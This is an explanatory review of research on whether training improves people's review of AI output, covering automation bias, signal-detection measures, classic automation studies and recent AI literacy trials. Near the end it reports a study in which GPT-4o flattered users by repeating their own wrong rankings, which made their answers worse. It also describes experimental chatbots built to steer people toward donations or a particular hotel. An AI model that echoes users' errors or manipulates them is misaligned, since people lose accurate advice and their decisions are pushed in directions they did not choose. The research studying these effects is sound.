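# Does training people to work with AI improve or erode their review of its output?

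## What is good review of AI output, and how is it measured?

Review of AI output means a person checking what an AI system has produced before anyone uses it. A doctor reads the diagnosis that a program suggests, a programmer reads code from an AI assistant, and a student looks over a chatbot's solution to a maths problem. Each then accepts, corrects or rejects the output. In many settings, this is the only check that can catch the system's mistakes before they have consequences. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, calls users "the last line of defense against AI failures". The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

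The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself lead to better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for what the system does. Review helps only if the reviewer notices when the output is wrong. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) put reliable error detection at the centre of effective oversight, and they count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Inaccuracy is easier to study because researchers can check the output against facts, whereas they must choose a standard of fairness before they can score reviewers on detecting unfairness.

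Employers, schools and regulators hope training will make people better at reviewing AI output. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as "better", and some obvious measures lead to the wrong answer.

### How review fails

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Both are behaviors, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, distinguish them from trust, which is an attitude. Trust makes people more inclined to rely on a system, but deadlines and heavy workloads do too, so someone who distrusts a chatbot may still use its answer when rushed.

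For that reason, a questionnaire about trust is a poor measure of review. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not much better, because the count includes cases where they would have reached the same answer alone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two more refined measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their own first answer and adopt the AI's. The "weight of advice" is how far they shift a numerical estimate toward the AI's. For example, a person who first guesses 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way. These measures show how much the advice influenced people, but not whether they should have followed it.

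Researchers want to measure "appropriate reliance", the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured it objectively, but no agreed way of doing so. They point out that a person who accepts every suggestion from a highly accurate system will perform well without having judged any of them. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their results may not apply to doctors or engineers.

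Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning of it. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong warning or instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both in an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert for a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

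Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Checking less is sometimes reasonable, since nobody needs to verify every suggestion from a spelling checker. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when they are near the end of a shift. A related process is habituation, a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly, such as a warning box or a request for approval.

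Review can also decline because the reviewer no longer knows enough to do it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes it from never-skilling, in which a trainee never acquires the skill, and from mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the system's errors into their own later reasoning. These losses are easy to miss because a correct diagnosis made with AI help doesn't show whether the doctor could have reached it alone.

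### Kinds of training

"Training" covers activities that have little in common. Awareness teaching explains how AI works, where it fails and why people should check it. A typical text explains that a chatbot predicts likely next words and can therefore produce fluent but false text. Tool-use training shows people how to get good results from AI, for instance by writing clearer prompts. In error practice, people review outputs that contain known errors and then learn what they missed. Real courses often mix these, so readers can't tell from a result for the whole course which part caused it.

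The three kinds of training probably affect review differently. Awareness teaching gives people a general reason to doubt AI output, but someone who knows that chatbots invent citations still has to work out whether a particular citation is invented. Tool-use training may improve the output, so that people meet fewer errors and perhaps stop looking for them. Error practice gives people feedback on the errors they missed, which the other two don't necessarily provide. Some of these expectations may turn out to be false.

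Experience using AI belongs in a separate category. Someone who has used an AI assistant every day for a year has seen thousands of outputs, but has seldom found out which of the accepted ones were wrong, because a missed error usually gives no sign at the time. Comparisons between heavy and light users are also hard to interpret, because people choose how much to use AI and the two groups may have differed from the start. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that professional experience with forensics or facial recognition does not on its own give people a reliable advantage in spotting AI-made pictures.

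### Why overall accuracy misleads

The natural measure of a reviewer is accuracy, the share of cases in which the final decision is right, but a reviewer can score well on it without catching any errors. If an AI system is right nine times in ten, a reviewer who accepts every output unread will score 90%.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight collections and included factual questions, reasoning puzzles, plans by AI agents that might be unsafe, and transcripts in which a model might be lying. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer among three raters.

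Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two forms of AI help. With "Top-N" help, Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose. With "iterative subtask delegation", Google's Gemini broke the question into parts, filled in the parts it answered consistently, and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit Gemini's answers.

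Shi and colleagues then split the items by whether the model had answered them correctly on its own. Accuracy when the model is wrong (q₀) is the share of items the model got wrong for which the human answer is correct. Accuracy when the model is right (q₁) is the same share for the items the model got right.

| Form of help | Overall accuracy, without → with help | Accuracy when the model is wrong | Accuracy when the model is right |
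|---|---|---|---|
| Top-N (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtask delegation (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Top-N help made almost no difference to overall accuracy, and subtask delegation raised it slightly. But on the items where a human check could have corrected the model, performance fell by about 16 points with Top-N help and about 14 points with subtask delegation.

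Overall accuracy is an average of q₀ and q₁, weighted by how often the model is wrong and how often it is right. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Out of every 100 items, unassisted raters were therefore right on about 12.7 that Sonnet got wrong (36.7% of 34.7), while raters with Top-N help were right on about 7.1. The assisted raters thus made over five fewer corrections per 100 items, but they gained nearly five correct answers on items Sonnet also got right, so overall accuracy changed by less than one point. An organisation that already has the model's answers gets little from the extra agreement and loses a good part of the corrections it was paying the raters to make.

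Some details suggest why people missed corrections. In a dataset of possible lies, Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was sometimes wrong when another on the list was right. In those cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right candidate only 11% of the time, although they could not see the ranking. In a dataset of cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers and contributed few of their own.

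Shi and colleagues state that these comparisons are observational and do not identify causal effects of the help. They ran each condition as a separate study on the recruitment platform Prolific, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. The drops are too large to be sampling noise across some 1,400 items, but differences between the groups of raters could account for part of them. The comparisons also use the model's standalone answer, which was not always the advice a rater saw. The experiment tested help during the task, and nobody received training in review.

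Their account of cleaning the data shows how small bookkeeping details can produce an apparent effect. In one data collection, the unassisted condition at first had about seven answers per question and the assisted conditions about three. Because a vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, working alone looked better than it was. In another, the software that read the answers silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted responses because of how people had typed them, compared with 0.08% under subtask delegation. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of assistance.

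### Suspicion and discrimination

Accuracy on the model's mistakes is close to the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects or rejects. Accuracy is slightly stricter, because a reviewer can reject a wrong answer and then give another wrong one. But the catch rate isn't enough on its own either, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. It should be measured together with the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer rejects.

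The rate at which reviewers catch bad output and the rate at which they wrongly flag good output tend to rise and fall together. Shi and colleagues found that on detailed plans for unsafe actions, raters were right 89.7% of the time without assistance, 81.2% with Top-N help and 84.9% with subtask delegation. On safe plans, accuracy rose with assistance. Assisted raters were generally less likely to call a plan unsafe, whether or not it was.

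Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, separates this general inclination from the ability to tell cases apart. Suppose that every output strikes the reviewer as dubious to some degree. Wrong outputs look more dubious on average, but the two groups overlap: some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects whatever looks worse. A suspicious reviewer has a low threshold, and so catches more errors and also rejects more good work. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups, in units of their standard deviation, and moving the threshold does not change it. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"):

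d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reviewer who rejects at random has equal catch and false alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters for training. A reviewer receives 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong. Before a course, the reviewer catches 4 of the 10 errors and rejects 9 of the 90 good outputs. After the course, the reviewer catches 6 errors but rejects 27 good outputs.

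| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 4 of 10 = 40% (z = −0.25) | 9 of 90 = 10% (z = −1.28) | 1.03 |
| After the course | 6 of 10 = 60% (z = 0.25) | 27 of 90 = 30% (z = −0.52) | 0.78 |

After the course, the reviewer is worse at telling correct output from incorrect output, even though the course provider can truthfully report that the catch rate rose by half. If the course had only made the reviewer more suspicious and left discrimination at 1.03, the reviewer would have caught about 7 errors instead of 6 at a false alarm rate of 30%.

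Whether the reviewer is worse after the course depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The reviewer caught two more errors but raised 18 more false alarms, nine for each extra catch. If a missed error does more than nine times the harm of a needless rejection, as it might with a drug dose, the more suspicious reviewer is safer. But an employer can often make reviewers more suspicious more easily, by telling them to reject more. Better discrimination is harder to achieve, and it is what most people mean when they say that training should improve review.

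A d′ calculated from a handful of errors is also very uncertain. If the reviewer in the example had caught 5 errors before the course instead of 4, the first d′ would have been 1.28. The formula assumes the two groups are equally spread out, and it gives no finite value when a reviewer catches all of the errors or none.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this approach to ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and news headlines. They treat accepting correct advice as the "hit", which reverses the labels used here but gives the same d′. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which is poor. People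 were also too reluctant to take advice, so underreliance reduced their accuracy more than overreliance did. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, barely better than chance. Berger and colleagues calculate that people would have done better on this task by deferring more. How much suspicion is useful depends on how good the AI is compared with the person checking it, so a course that teaches doubt can worsen the judgements of people who already defer too little.

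Research on fake news offers an example of training that raised suspicion without improving discrimination. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn misinformation tactics by spreading misinformation themselves. In the first evaluations, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before, which the developers took as a sign that it worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a re-analysis that used signal detection methods. In all but two of the experiments, players had become more sceptical of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. Since most news that people see is true, Seabrooke and colleagues expect this effect to do more harm than good. The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose outputs are mostly right.

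Telling people to be sceptical of AI can also fail to improve their review. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave people mock AI advice on classifying images, lowered its quality partway through, and told some of them to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. The instruction did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to a summary by TRR 318, the research centre at Paderborn University behind the study. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a school experiment in Estonia. Students who read a text on ChatGPT's limits rejected more of its right answers but did not accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones.

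### What a study of training needs

To show whether training improves review, a study needs a comparison group without the training. People who take the same kind of test twice may do better the second time because they have practised, or because the second set of questions is easier. In one of the two exceptions in the *Bad News* re-analysis, discrimination improved moderately among 1,002 participants in India after the game, but they had all seen one set of headlines before it and another set afterwards. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them, they found no improvement.

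The test must contain enough right and wrong outputs to estimate how accurately people judge each kind, because training can affect the two differently. In an earlier experiment that Kamali and colleagues describe, training people to spot AI-made images raised accuracy on artificial faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. In their own study, 32 US intelligence analysts took a 30-minute training session, and overall accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 27.7 points. So training can also make people less likely to mistake real images for artificial ones. Kamali and colleagues balanced the image sets carefully, but every analyst received the training and had already judged 40 images before it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

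The proportion of errors also matters. Half of the images in that experiment were artificial, and laboratory tests often make half of the AI's answers wrong. Errors may be rare at work, and people who expect one in every two items probably look harder than people who expect one in fifty. An organisation can instead test reviewers at work by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and checking whether reviewers catch them. Ordinary review records don't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they missed.

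Finally, the test has to come some time after the training. Kamali and colleagues tested their analysts straight after the session, so we don't know how much the analysts would still have known a month later, and employers need the skill to last much longer than that. Gains can fade quickly. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports a randomised trial of a five-day game in which players became better at recognising false claims, but the improvement had gone by the follow-up. Deskilling takes even longer to show, and researchers have to test people later with the AI switched off to detect it, as Greengrass proposes for doctors.

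## What did earlier research on automation show about complacency and training?

For decades before language models existed, psychologists studied how people check machines. They worked mostly with pilots, chemical and power plant operators, and students who played those roles in simulators. The systems were simpler than today's AI. They included autopilots that hold an aircraft on course and alarms that sound when a pressure leaves its normal range. But the people had much the same job as someone reviewing AI output, which was to watch a system that usually worked and notice when it didn't.

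### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Automation also removes the practice that prepares people for either task.

An experienced operator adjusting an industrial plant by hand makes few moves, and the output goes smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has long only watched an automatic controller may have become a novice again. This person also takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

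Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge therefore expected trainees to understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators in 1983 could still cope because many had learned the job by hand before the automation arrived, but their successors would not have that experience.

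Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company also often installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and Bainbridge concluded that an operator who is then asked to check those decisions "has been given an impossible task."

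The paper's remedies are mainly forms of practice. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, training should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known faults. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge rejected the idea of making the computer fail more often on purpose because, although this would keep operators alert, it would also teach them to distrust the computer. Airports later avoided this problem by showing baggage screeners fake threats, which doesn't make the equipment less reliable.

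Bainbridge based the argument in this paper on other people's studies and on reasoning about what operators do, not on a new experiment. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reassessed the argument in three fields that depend on technology and found that systems had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Complacency and automation bias in the cockpit

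In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice when that system failed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability.

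When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This complicates Bainbridge's account, in which watching a quiet display is hard in itself. People stopped watching when other work needed their attention and they had no recent reason to check the automation. Most people who review AI output at work also have other tasks.

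Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied automation bias, including both the omission and commission errors described earlier. In a 1999 experiment, they had 80 students use a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid had a far lower response rate than students who relied on the flight instruments alone. This comparison covers only events where the aid failed, so it doesn't measure the aid's overall usefulness.

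The same group then tested whether instructions, training or accountability could reduce the bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, and trained some of them about automation bias and the errors it leads to. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question, whereas an event the system fails to report gives them no prompt to look for a problem. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

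Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied accountability by putting professional pilots, used to cockpits with computer displays, through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Employers can impose accountability more easily than they can make people feel accountable. The researchers also found this pattern only in a later analysis, so it may just mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible.

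When the pilots described how they had reached a decision, they also tended to "remember" cues that had never been there but that they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. Reviewers may therefore be honest but mistaken when an organisation asks them what they checked.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology asked whether letting trainees experience an automated system's failures works better than just warning them that it can fail. Its experiments used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which controls conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. When a fault occurs, an automated aid raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. The software logs every click,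 so the researchers could measure operators' checking separately from their final decisions.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported on 23 engineering students. The researchers told all of them that their diagnostic aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, about half of the students also met two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and received feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the test afterward, the aid twice missed a fault and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

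| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks for information per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

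The first two rows show a large benefit, although the groups were so small that each student shifts the percentages by about ten points. The warning did little to protect the students who had received nothing else, but the third row shows that after one missed alarm they did nearly as well as the others. This suggests that people learn quickly from a failure.

The last two rows show that students who had learned not to rely on the alarm still relied on the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues regard this as partly sensible, since a fault in one function is not necessarily evidence about another, but they conclude that training needs to include failures of every function people depend on.

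Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had tested the opposite case, in work published in 2006 and 2008, by giving trainees wrong diagnoses. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no problem. Exposure to failures again improved checking only of the function that had failed.

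The training's effect on whether people followed a wrong diagnosis is less clear. Five of the 24 participants in the 2008 experiment (about 21%) did so, too few to usefully compare the groups. Those five had generally checked less beforehand, but this doesn't show that the training prevented the error.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier wrong diagnosis, 9 followed the final one, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

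Students who had experienced the early failure also checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others), and they did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline as trust returned.

However, the result rests on only 11 mistakes in total, and the early failure came at most a couple of hours before the test. Each student's final decision concerned a single wrong diagnosis, so the experiment roughly measured how often students caught an error, not how well they could tell wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

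### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues found that failing to check explains only some of the errors people miss, though most discussions of complacency assume it is the reason. In another experiment in the same paper, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading when the numbers didn't fit, while those who missed it had kept their usual pace.

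In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked people what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 6 had not checked all the necessary readings, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. The other 4 had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly, and 3 of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who write down numbers without noticing them.

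Training that told those four students to check every output would not have helped, because they had already done that. A log of their clicks would have shown no fault in their review. Writing about computer alerts in health care, Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly note that "over-reliance" sounds like a single cause, when several different mechanisms can lead people to miss an error. They add that organisations favour training as the response, although it does not address all of those mechanisms.

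Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They wrote that automation bias also affects both experts and novices, in teams as well as individually, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

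That last conclusion is too strong if "prevent" means "reduce". Skitka and colleagues had reduced commission errors through training, and the 2012 experiment found fewer such errors among people who had seen the aid fail. The conclusion is easier to defend if it means that no training tested by then had eliminated the bias. The finding on practice is easier to accept, because ordinary practice with a reliable system seldom shows people an error they missed.

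### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Reliable systems create another problem because their errors are rare. In visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered picture, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in a task that resembled baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

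Their explanation was that a searcher who keeps finding nothing, and is nearly always right to report nothing, gives up sooner on each picture. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, published in 2007, found that rare targets moved people's threshold for reporting a target but left their d′ about the same. Several attempts to move the threshold back failed, but short retraining periods in which targets were common and people received full feedback did work.

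People can miss a larger share of errors and still miss fewer in total. With the figures from 2005, 1,000 pictures at 50% prevalence contain 500 targets, and people miss 35 of them. At 1% prevalence there are 10 targets, and people miss 3. By analogy, an organisation that replaces an unreliable AI system with a reliable one may end up with fewer undetected errors even though its reviewers have become worse at catching them. But it would be wrong to assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors as before.

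### From gauges to text and code

The process-control experiments gave people an unusually good chance of catching errors. The simulated life-support system could develop only nine faults, each with its own symptoms, and two to four readings were usually enough to confirm or refute a diagnosis. Those readings did not depend on the aid, so if it reported a blocked valve, people could check the flow meter to see whether that was true.

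People reviewing AI-written text and code often have no such second gauge. Someone has to read the original to find out whether a summary is faithful, and checking an essay or a program thoroughly may take nearly as much work as writing it. Parts of the output can be easier to verify, since a reader can look up a citation and a programmer can run tests. But tests only cover the behaviour somebody thought to test, and a real citation may not support the sentence it follows.

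The Berlin simulator provides some evidence that people check less when checking takes more effort. Students verified diagnoses almost completely when they only had to open a few readings. They verified less thoroughly for the most complex faults, where they also had to try out control actions and watch the effects. The decline was clearest among students whose aid carried out the repair by itself, who mostly skipped the control actions. If people skip parts of a check that takes a few extra clicks, they will probably skip more when the check means reading several hundred lines of code.

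Exposure to failures may also have a narrow effect when people train with language models. A false statement in an AI answer resembles a wrong diagnosis, because it gives the reviewer something to examine. A missing warning, or a missing security check in a program, is more like an alarm that never sounds. People who have practised spotting invented citations may be no better at noticing what an answer leaves out. Error practice with language models is the nearest modern equivalent of the Berlin training, but its designers have to consider far more than nine possible failures.

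## Does teaching people how AI works and fails help them catch its mistakes?

Awareness teaching is the easiest kind of training to provide. A school can hand out a text, and a hospital can run a half-hour session. The Berlin experiments give some reason to doubt that it helps people catch mistakes, since a warning alone did little to help students notice the first fault their automated aid missed.

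The results so far are mixed. A short text on ChatGPT's limits made students reject more of its correct answers, while a two-hour workshop got younger pupils to question a chatbot more. Trials with trained doctors show that wrong AI advice still misleads them, but these trials had no untrained group for comparison.

### Learning how a chatbot works

In October 2024, Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. The puzzles came from a competition for pupils four or five years younger, so the maths was within the students' reach. For each puzzle, the students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if not, picked one of four others.

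Before the puzzles, 19 randomly chosen students spent a little over four minutes reading about ChatGPT's limitations, how it predicts the next piece of text and how to write prompts, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only the general introduction, which took them about a minute.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
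| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Only the increase in rejected right answers is statistically significant, not the increase in rejected wrong answers. With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in overreliance to a 13-point rise, so the text may have helped more than the averages suggest. The gap in d′ could also be due to chance.

Students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 69 times but then chose the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Guessing among the four options would have produced about 17. Most of these students had probably not solved the puzzle, so they had little to go on except their general opinion of ChatGPT. A text about ChatGPT can change that opinion but can't improve their maths, which may explain why it didn't help more.

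Puppart and Aru attribute much of the overreliance to fast thinking. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones, so slower decisions were associated with rejecting answers in general. Reading the full text didn't slow students down. Those who read it also didn't report learning more about ChatGPT's limitations than the comparison group, perhaps because they already knew about them.

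Two earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite had better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced overreliance with a short text that warned people an AI model performs worse on unfamiliar data, and Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and underreliance with a five-minute text. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people when to be suspicious, which is more useful than telling them that a system sometimes fails.

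A more elaborate lesson on how chatbots work did change behaviour in a preregistered randomised trial. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 US adults either watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI or complete a tutorial in which they acted as a language model. The tutorial group predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between responses according to a scoring system, and saw after each choice whether their score had gone up or down.

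Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a cause, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting a particular one. People who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. For example, if half of the comparison group had complied, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

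This is a benefit, but not evidence that people became better at catching errors. A donation request isn't right or wrong the way a puzzle answer is, and people complied less with both the charity chatbot and the one without a cause. Fan and colleagues argue that people did distinguish between the chatbots, because those who paid gave more to the charity after the tutorial ($71.81 on average, compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18, compared with $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation and had people write persuasive messages, so it taught them about persuasion as well as AI.

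### Learning to question the answer

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer course, a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. Pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers together as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. The workshop therefore combined teaching about how AI works and fails with training in using it and some practice in judging its answers.

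Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed and tended to produce poor answers, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
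| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The small difference on good prompts could be chance, so there is no clear sign that the workshop made pupils reject good prompts too. The largest change was in follow-up questions. A pupil who accepts a vague prompt and then asks a follow-up question has noticed that something is missing from the answer, or at least has not stopped at the first reply. But the comparison covers only vague prompts, so it doesn't show whether the workshop also led pupils to ask needless questions after good answers.

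The study's closest measure of review was pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly. In both groups, these judgements were more accurate after good prompts than after vague ones, and the difference was larger among workshop pupils. Clerc and colleagues take this to mean that the workshop pupils judged more accurately. The evidence is indirect. To protect pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the chats, so they knew what kind of answer each prompt usually produced but not what each pupil had seen.

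They also calculated a d′ for telling good prompts from vague ones. It was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could be chance. They think the workshop mainly encouraged pupils to act on doubts they already had. That would be useful for reviewers who suspect an error but might otherwise let it pass.

The main weakness is that the researchers could not assign pupils to groups at random, because the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but were absent for the test, and the researchers excluded 19 others who did not finish all six problems. The groups had given similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but the researchers had no measure of their ability in science. A difference in ability could easily explain the one-point gap in final scores, but it is less likely to explain why one group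 asked twice as many follow-up questions as the other.

Questioning a chatbot can also help keep the user's own mistakes out of its advice. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items in imagined survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. The worse a person's first ranking was, the worse GPT-4o's advice was, and people whose mistakes reappeared in that advice ended up with less accurate rankings.

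After two such tasks, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 people watched a second video with general tips on writing prompts, while the other 32 watched one on how to avoid sycophancy, for instance by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. Everyone then did two more tasks.

The sycophancy lesson did not make final rankings more accurate than the general tips did, and GPT-4o kept repeating users' wrong items about as often. But the odds that it would put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had were about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. Part of that change may be a return to normal, because on a related measure, the lesson group's errors had matched GPT-4o's unusually closely at the start. Both groups had learned about sycophancy from the first video, so the experiment doesn't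 test teaching people about it against teaching them nothing.

Koyuturk and colleagues measured what the chatbot produced and how good the final rankings were, but not whether people recognised bad advice. Someone who has learned to ask for criticism may get better output without getting better at reviewing it.

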